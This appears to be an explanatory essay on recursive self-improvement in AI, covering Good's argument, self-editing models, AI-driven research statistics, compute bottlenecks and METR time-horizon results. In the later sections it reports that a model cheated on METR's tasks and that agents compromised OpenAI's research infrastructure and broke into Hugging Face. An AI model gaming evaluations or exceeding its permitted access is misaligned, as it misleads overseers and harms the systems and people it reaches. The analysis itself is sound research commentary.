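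The participants may also have got less out of the models than they could have. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, although those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before it ended. Hong and colleagues expect both the models and people's skill in using them to improve, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of what frontier AI could make possible.

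## AI changing its own design

A language model that has learned from much of what people publish has learned a good deal about how to build language models, and it can apply this knowledge to its successors. No hominin could do anything similar for brains. Undirected natural selection roughly tripled the size of the hominin brain in about three million years, which is at least 100,000 generations, so brains grew by an average of about 0.001% per generation.

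Education changes the brain much faster than evolution does. Learning to read changes the connections between neurons, but, as Yudkowsky noted, people can't use what they learn to get larger brains or faster neurons. Someone who studies neuroscience for 40 years still has a brain of the same design as everyone else's.

*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this doesn't require a single AI to rewrite itself, because the process can also run through people, many AI agents, automated tests and computing infrastructure. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a demanding test. Each system has to help build one that is better at making improvements, so that the next step of similar size takes less effort or the same effort achieves more. These gains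 also have to continue from one system to the next. A company that uses AI to write its code passes this test only if the resulting models also make the next improvement easier.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good put forward the original argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divides the argument into three premises:

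1. AI will reach human level.
2. Soon afterwards, people or AIs will extend it beyond the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that, AI will be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

Each premise assumes that nothing gets in the way, such as a war or a decision to stop.

The second premise explains much of the difference between AI and hominins. It holds only if people create human-level AI by what Chalmers calls an *extendible* method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't improve the process to have more intelligent children. A developer who creates an AI by machine learning can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Genetic engineering, drugs or implants might one day make human brains extendible too, but Chalmers expects the biological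 parts to limit how fast such brains could work.

The third premise is that each gain in intelligence produces a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which may be false. Chalmers gives an example in which a 10% increase in intelligence leads to only a 5% increase in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. If the increases kept halving, every generation would be more intelligent than the last, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%. The argument therefore requires both that machines can improve on themselves and that the improvements don't shrink too quickly.

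Chalmers also shows that the argument works for any ability that helps to create systems with more of that ability, so it doesn't depend on a single quantity called intelligence. Programming is a plausible candidate. Other abilities would then grow only if they were correlated with it. An explosion in programming ability might, for example, improve science without improving judgement.

### Rewriting tools and training data

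The easiest part of an AI system to change is the program around the model, which supplies its instructions and tools. In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites this part of itself. A language model proposes a change to the agent's code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. It keeps working versions in an archive, and later changes can start from any of them. After 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

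Rewriting the agent is a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at the next rewrite. But the weights of its language model never changed, so the gains came from better use of abilities the model already had. This limits how far the method can go with any one model.

SEAL, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) presented in 2025, also changes the weights. The model reads a passage, writes notes about what follows from it, and trains on the notes. The researchers also trained it to write the kinds of notes that led to better answers. When the model answered questions without seeing the passage again, it got 33.5% right after training on the passage alone and 47% after also training on its notes. The researchers could easily tell good notes from bad ones because the questions had known answers.

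Open-ended research rarely has an answer key. If a model marks its own work, it may also approve its own mistakes, because the same weights produced both the work and the marks. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, tried to reduce this problem by having copies work in teams. They used a Qwen model with 27 billion weights in three roles:

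- As planner, it writes a plan for a team of copies, including what each should do and what information it should pass on.
- As worker, it carries out the plan.
- As judge, it compares the result with the best one so far and gives the planner feedback.

Once the model has found good plans for a set of research tasks, it trains on records of its best work. The researchers remove the plans from these records, so the model has to learn to organise the work without them. The trained model then takes over all three roles, and the cycle starts again.

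After two cycles, the model's score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times as high as before on four public research benchmarks. A model can raise this ratio by scoring higher or by writing less, so a 1.6-fold increase doesn't mean it solved 60% more problems. Its improvements at planning and judging matter more for recursive self-improvement. Although it had trained only on carrying out tasks, it found good plans faster, and its accuracy as a judge rose from 73% to 93%.

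This evidence suggests that the improved model was also better at making improvements, as Good's argument requires. Two cycles are too few to tell whether the gains would continue. The small model also had some help from stronger ones, since GPT-5.5 wrote the training tasks. Lee and colleagues found that planning limited progress more than judging did, so even with an accurate judge, the model may not think of something better to try.

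### Editing weights directly

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT described *weight-space programming*, an alternative to ordinary training in which a language model reads and edits another network's weights much as a programmer edits code.

MIT researchers gave GPT-6 Astra access to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 800 million weights. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, the model repeated itself until it ran out of space in 85 of the first 96 test answers. Astra traced the repetition to a signal from two of the model's layers and weakened it. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) reports that the edit changed 64 columns of numbers in each of the two layers, or 131,072 weights in total, about 0.016% of the model.

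| Test of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics answers that ran out of space | 93% | 33.1% |

The edit made the model's MATH-500 score six times as high, but it probably added no mathematical skill. The share of answers that ran out of space fell by 60 percentage points, more than enough to explain the 40-point rise in the score. Astra had removed an obstacle to using a skill the model already had, and it could do little for a model without that obstacle. When the researchers tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely repeated itself, the best score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

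Astra was editing a much smaller model, but in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), by Fan and colleagues, a model with 27 billion weights edits itself. It looks at which of its answers were wrong, searches its weights for the cause, and changes them. One edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on problems it had not seen. The researchers also gave it a damaged copy of itself that could solve almost nothing. It repaired the copy without reading the original weights, restoring more than 80% of the original accuracy on image tasks it had not seen.

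This is the most literal case of an AI changing its own design, but it falls well short of an intelligence explosion, which would require each edited model to be better than the last at finding the next edit, over many rounds. Repairing a damaged copy is also easier in one respect than designing a better model, because a working version is known to be possible.

A language model can also write new parts for a model. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes an agent that added skills to a small model by writing new neurons and attention heads, the components that let a model relate one token to another. Each addition has a gate that stays at exactly zero unless the right kind of input appears, so the model handles other text as before. This avoids the forgetting that further training often causes. The additions gave the model only specific skills and did not improve it in general.

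### Access without understanding

An AI with access to its own weights can read every number in the file and still not know what any of them does. A weight of −0.180 has no meaning by itself, because its effect depends on the weights before and after it. Very different lists of numbers can also produce the same behaviour. For example, a program can reorder a layer of 1,000 neurons in more than 10<sup>2,500</sup> ways without changing the network's output, as long as it rearranges the connections to match. Similarly, people use neurons to recognise faces but cannot find out how by introspection.

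Researchers disagree about how well language models can read a neural network's weights. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports the MIT group's claim that Astra could tell from the weights alone that one network had learned to play the video game Pong. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested a different language model on small image-recognition networks, changing the order of the labels and using both familiar and unfamiliar datasets. It concluded that the model mostly did simple arithmetic on nearby weights and relied on what it already knew about common datasets, rather than following a signal through the whole network.

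That result may not apply to Astra, but tests of several leading models also found clear limits. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) set 42 tasks that involved reading, repairing, writing and compressing networks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535, where 1 is perfect. GPT-6.1 Sol attempted 38 of the tasks and scored 0.568 on them, compared with 0.546 for Opus. The agents could read small networks and write working ones for simple control tasks, but they could not yet repair language models or distinguish impossible edits from difficult ones.

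Successful edits are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem, because an AI can also find them by trial and error. Astra could run the small model for up to 50 rounds while it worked. Suppose an AI tests 50 useless edits, each on 100 problems that the model solves half the time. By luck alone, the best edit will seem to improve the model's score by about ten percentage points. The MIT group and Fan and colleagues both tested their edits on new problems, which exposes this kind of luck, so their gains are probably real. But an edit can work on new problems even if the AI that found it doesn't know why. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) therefore proposes an optimisation method that also tests edits by running the model, and asks what a language model adds to it.

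There is also some doubt about how well networks perform when language models write them from scratch. The MIT group reported that small game-playing ones beat networks trained with PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) credits a colleague with pointing out that the PPO networks were probably poorly tuned, which would make them easy to beat.

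Evolution improved brains without understanding them, so an AI might improve its own weights the same way. But it would have to test every change, and a change that helps on the tests may do harm elsewhere. Testing also takes much less computation for a small model, and the networks in the MIT experiments were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, quoted in a Hindustan Times report, suspects that Astra could edit them only because it had trained on accounts of people doing so. A full understanding of the largest models is still a long way off, according to the same report.

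### Building the next model

AI has made the most progress in changing its own design through ordinary research and engineering. It writes training code, runs experiments and helps decide what to try next. AI companies supply nearly all the figures on this work. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. It has also reported that Claude made training code run 52 times as fast.

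*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several more figures. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. The lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less.

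Despite these figures, Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress. Even if the 26% of work that Claude led had taken no time, and the rest had taken as long as before, the work as a whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. The 52-fold speed-up is an even weaker measure of overall progress, because it depends on how inefficient the code was at the start. A program that already runs at half the speed the hardware allows can at most double its speed without a change of method.

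A fourfold gain in staff productivity wouldn't double the pace of research either, if it relied heavily on computing power. Economists often assume that the contribution of an input is proportional to its share of costs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. On that assumption, four times as much researcher effort would increase total research effort by a factor of

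$$4^{1/3} \approx 1.6$$

The assumption is crude, and people still do some AI research that AI can't take over. But even if the staff's estimate were right, progress would not necessarily have doubled.

### When improvement speeds up

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines whether progress would accelerate if AIs did all the research on AI software while the amount of hardware stayed the same. Better software lets the same hardware run more AI researchers, which speeds up progress. But the easiest discoveries come first, so each further improvement takes more work.

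The simplest example starts with one AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and progress speeds up. In theory, the software's efficiency would then become infinite after eight months, but physical limits would stop it before then.

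Eth and Davidson summarise the outcome with a number *r*, which says how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the one before. The number of AI researchers has also doubled, so the time needed changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is greater than 1, and more time if *r* is less than 1. The following times assume the first doubling takes a month.

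| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.59 times | 14 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | 4.8 months |
| 2.4 | 0.67 times | 3 months |

Progress can be very fast even while it is slowing down. With *r* at 0.7, the first five doublings would take only about ten months and make the software 32 times as efficient.

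Eth and Davidson think *r* is probably above 1. They rely mainly on Epoch AI's comparison of growth in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. For image recognition, the median estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Other estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Early results for language models suggested a value at least as high as the one for image recognition.

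The range for image recognition includes both a slowdown and a rapid acceleration. In the table, ten doublings take almost two years longer at one end of the range than at the other. The estimates also mostly measure how efficiently developers can train a model, while the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently the hardware can run one. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use more efficient training to build a more capable model, which would make each AI researcher better.

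### The compute bottleneck

The main objection to the model is that researchers need both ideas and computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. If the number of AI researchers doubled while the hardware stayed the same, each would have half as much computing power for experiments. The historical estimates of *r* may hide this problem. Computing power was growing along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from their hardware.

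Eth and Davidson accept that limited computing power and long training runs would slow progress, but they don't think either would necessarily prevent an acceleration. More efficient algorithms let the same hardware run more experiments, and they could also shorten training runs. This is a good reply if experiments on small models can show what works on large ones.

There is evidence that some improvements work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others that estimated gains from better algorithms at 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. They illustrate an extreme version with the formula

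$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further has no effect until *T* grows too. If AI worked this way, a million AI researchers could invent excellent algorithms that nobody had the computing power to use.

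Nobody has measured how closely this formula matches reality. Whitfill and Wu, whose study Cunningham and colleagues cite, tried to estimate how well extra researchers can substitute for extra computing power, but their results were inconclusive. A company could answer much of this question by giving teams random amounts of staff and computing power and comparing their progress, but the experiment would be expensive.

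### The strength of the feedback today

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether feedback from AI is already strong enough to keep accelerating progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On past trends, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index.

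One estimate is that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which implies an *r* of about 1. At that value, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress going at the same pace. The 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency must then make the AI useful enough to double research effort, which works out to an increase of about 15% per point.

The best available figure is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated, it has grown by

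$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$$

for each point. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by a little under 50%, where 100% is needed. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun, but they also think the gain per point has been rising.

This is consistent with Eth and Davidson's model, which begins once AI does all the research, so that doubling AI's efficiency doubles the research workforce. In 2026 AI did only part of the research, so the same improvement added less to that workforce. Together, the two results suggest that the feedback should strengthen as AI takes over more of the work, unless a shortage of computing power or data weakens it.

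The conclusion about 2026 is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to between 7% and 8%, so the 9% figure would exceed it. But the 9% figure holds only if research effort rises as much as staff productivity. If staff account for only a third of research effort, the figure falls to about 3%, below the threshold on either estimate.

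Even if acceleration began, it might affect only part of AI research. Suppose training requires two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's share to almost nothing would halve the total computing power needed, and progress would then stall until somebody improved the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think an acceleration is more likely to start with abilities that are easy to test, such as programming and mathematics, and that it may not extend to the wider economy. Still, an AI that was good only at testable problems might discover a better way for models to learn from experience, which would help with everything else.

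Forecasts depend heavily on what people are asked to predict. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20%, and experienced forecasters 8%, that *effective compute* (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% probability that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast could come true without the acceleration METR asked about, because diminishing returns and a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit progress after AI can replace human researchers.

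## Why fast and copyable AI has not yet overtaken people

By late 2026, AI companies could run thousands of copies of a model day and night and give them problems from almost any field, but people still ran the companies and everything else. In July, an Asia Times article argued that humans had already invented machines smarter than themselves, but said the world was much the same.

There are at least four possible reasons why AI has not yet overtaken people. A single copy may lack important abilities, or may make too many mistakes to finish long jobs. The people and organisations around it may not keep up with it. Or people may remain in control because they own the hardware and decide what runs on it. All four could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about what will happen as models improve.

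### What a single copy can't do

More copies of an AI can make up for a lack of time, but they can't supply an ability that the work requires and every copy lacks. Similarly, a billion chimpanzees thinking a hundred times faster than usual would still not build a rocket. No single person could either, but people can build on one another's knowledge, which chimpanzees barely do.

Forecasts of enormous AI workforces often assume that each AI can do a person's whole job. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* predicted that the hardware of 2027 might run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, assuming that people think at 100 tokens a minute. If people think at 380 words (about 500 tokens) a minute, the rate Epoch AI uses, the number falls to 20 million. Either workforce would be far larger than the world's AI research staff, provided that each AI could do all of a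 researcher's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by September the company had what it calls a research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests of AI models (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026), and some of the new tasks required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Usefulness is partly a matter of taste, but taste alone is unlikely to explain that result. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

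Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness when they had agents work on the questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but their research did not convince the people who wrote the papers.

The way developers train models probably explains some of this. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check an answer immediately. It works much less well for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

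### Small errors over long jobs

An AI can have every ability a job requires and still fail because the job is long. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p<sup>n</sup>*.

| Success on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

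Cutting an AI's error rate to a tenth lets it do jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success. An AI that checks its work also succeeds more often than its initial error rate suggests. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches nine in ten of those mistakes and redoes the steps, it completes about 90% of 100-step jobs instead of 37%. People also make many mistakes, and they get rockets into orbit largely by checking their work.

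METR's *time horizon* measures how long a task a model can complete, in terms of the time a person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, and the model may finish several times faster than a person.

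METR's long tasks resemble debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals the next fault. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people or copies of an AI could do one each. The time horizon therefore measures an ability that extra copies can't easily supply.

It has grown very quickly. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these figures:

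| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of where its ability ended. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

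Metavert reports that METR's estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated: about 11 hours if it counted them as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

The November update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. If both figures are right and the trend holds, in about 20 months models will be able to finish tasks that take a person a working year, or 1,800 hours.

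Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. In December 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If a model made fatal mistakes at a constant rate while it worked, its chance of finishing a task of length *t* would be

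$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where *h* is its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would then be about 0.32*h*, which is 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. The measured value is less than a third of that. The estimates rest on few tasks, but steadily accumulating mistakes don't seem to be the whole explanation.

Differences between tasks would explain the gap better. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help with the mixed third, but probably not with the tasks it always failed.

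### Shorter horizons on real work

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam compares METR's results with OpenAI's charts of how its own researchers use agents. OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam puts their 80% horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, at roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026. METR's estimate of the same measure for Claude Mythos Preview was three hours, twelve times as long.

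The two figures measure slightly different things. METR times people who are new to a project. Someone who already knows the project would finish sooner, so a three-hour METR task might take an OpenAI researcher much less time. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when the scoring covers the whole result rather than only what a program can test.

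Naam's measure is also strict, because it counts a task as a failure if anyone stepped in. In the six months before September, OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents therefore completed some half-day tasks alone, even though nobody could rely on them for 15-minute ones. An intervention doesn't prove that the agent would otherwise have failed, since a researcher may have changed the request. Still, OpenAI says agents need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks.

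Newer data have not closed the gap. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. This may be partly because researchers hand over harder work as the models improve, making a one-hour task in October harder than one in June. OpenAI saw researchers delegate longer and higher-level tasks over the year.

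### Work that stays with people

An agent that does its part well may still have to wait for someone. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI and, to account for other trends, used colleagues whose AI use had not changed as a comparison group.

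Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising with practice. The company came close to its target only in the tenth month, when it was labelling about 90% of changes as written by AI. If AI writes nearly all the code and output only doubles, developers must have been spending much of their time on something other than writing code.

Review took up some of the gain. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before, and people increasingly approved them without comment. Automated tools soon reviewed more of the changes than people did. The share of changes that engineers later reversed or had to fix did not rise, so there is no sign yet that lighter review did harm.

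He and colleagues consider their result closer to an upper bound than an average, because the company was keen on AI and did not limit its use. Developers also chose when to start using it and how much, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The gain was mostly in newer code, with almost none in the oldest.

A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), found that most of the gain disappears before software reaches users. It covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan, developers started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap for the latest tools,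 with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. Economists often represent such a case with the formula

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

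where *Y* is output, *A* is AI effort, *H* is human effort and *σ* is the elasticity. The equal weights are only an illustration. An elasticity of 0.25 makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *H* stays at 1 while *A* rises from 1 to 2.8, output rises by 24%. If *A* then rises without limit, output never gets more than 26% above where it began. A firm in this position has already collected nearly all the benefit it can get from more copies.

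The outcome depends enormously on the elasticity. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies this kind of formula to AI research, with *ρ* at −0.2. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would make software progress about 30 times as fast. Nobody has a good estimate of *ρ* for AI research. The value for software development can change, because it depends on which tasks AI can do. If AI became good enough at deciding what to build and whether to release it, firms would no longer have to wait for people to make those decisions.

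A firm can run ten times as many copies of an AI to write apps, but its potential customers still have the same number of hours in the day to use them. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

Naam's figures for OpenAI also suggest a bottleneck, since tokens per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments rose 1.6-fold, but neither number appears in the text of OpenAI's report. The report says that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 alongside greater use of agents, and that computing power had also grown. Some of the 1.6-fold rise may therefore have come from more hardware rather than from AI.

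The 124-fold figure exaggerates the loss, because researchers had used agents so little before. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. If running time grew in proportion to tokens, agents had earlier worked only 0.025 days for each human day, so human and AI labour together would have risen from 1.025 to 4.1 days, or fourfold. Getting 1.6 times the experiments from four times the labour is still a poor return, but it's close to what one would expect if researchers' work made up a third of the input to AI research and computing power most of the rest.

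The number of experiments also does not measure their quality. When an agent helps a researcher drop a bad idea, the researcher runs one fewer experiment, which makes the agent look less useful in Naam's comparison.

### Who decides what runs

People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide whether to run, pause or release a model. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training environments, then restored it with more restrictions. In August, it confined Astra to more secure environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the hardware allotted to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59%. Other models took over about 85% of the hardware that Astra-class models had lost.

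OpenAI's staff could take hardware away from a model within days, but they kept the hardware in use. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that people can shut AI off, and that greed is the main reason they don't. He points out that a person at OpenAI launched the exercise in which agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that a physical firewall would have prevented the attack. That is fair, but owning the hardware did not help OpenAI stop the agents until somebody noticed what they were doing.

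Ownership is a better explanation for why AI has not taken control than for why it has achieved so little for its owners. A company that pays for millions of tokens wants as much useful work from them as possible. If one copy could run a profitable business alone, its owner would want to start a thousand more. The modest rise in software releases must have other causes, such as bottlenecks or abilities that AI lacks.

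This also means that continued human control is weak evidence about AI's ability. If an AI could outdo people at everything but ran only when its owners chose, the same people would be in charge as with a much weaker AI. A stronger test is whether owners can hand over whole jobs to it.

### Worth less than claimed, or not yet able enough

One reading of this record is that speed and copying are worth less than their advocates claim. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will continue to limit AI's contribution to its own development, and that adding agents and computing power will bring more loss and repetition. Naam holds a similar view.

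The other reading is that speed and copying matter only after a single copy passes some threshold of ability. The threshold need not involve a sudden change in the AI, because a small gain in reliability can greatly reduce the number of copies needed. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, a 1,000-step project would take about 23,000 attempts per success on average, but at 99.9% it would take fewer than three. This assumes that failures are independent and that someone can recognise the successful attempt.

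Volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that people spend about $2,500 of labour on each further 1% of speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

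Running longer or spending more on experiments did not help the two older models but helped the newer ones somewhat, which is consistent with a threshold. The newer models still had diminishing returns after crossing it. People would have gained about 4% for $10,000 at METR's rate, and even the best model was cheaper than people only on budgets up to about $3,300.

Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to progress in AI research as it has in mathematics. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes his observation that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and had solved a Millennium Prize problem by 2026. Mathematics is the most favourable example, because a program can check a proof. Each kind of work may have its own threshold. Reed (2026) likewise argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough to produce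 general superintelligence.

The best evidence that AI has begun to cross a threshold in AI research comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had not previously found a sustained doubling in its pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

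The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected that year's speed-up to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considers these polls very weak evidence. If the estimates were even roughly right, most of the gain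 in individual speed did not carry over to the company's overall progress.

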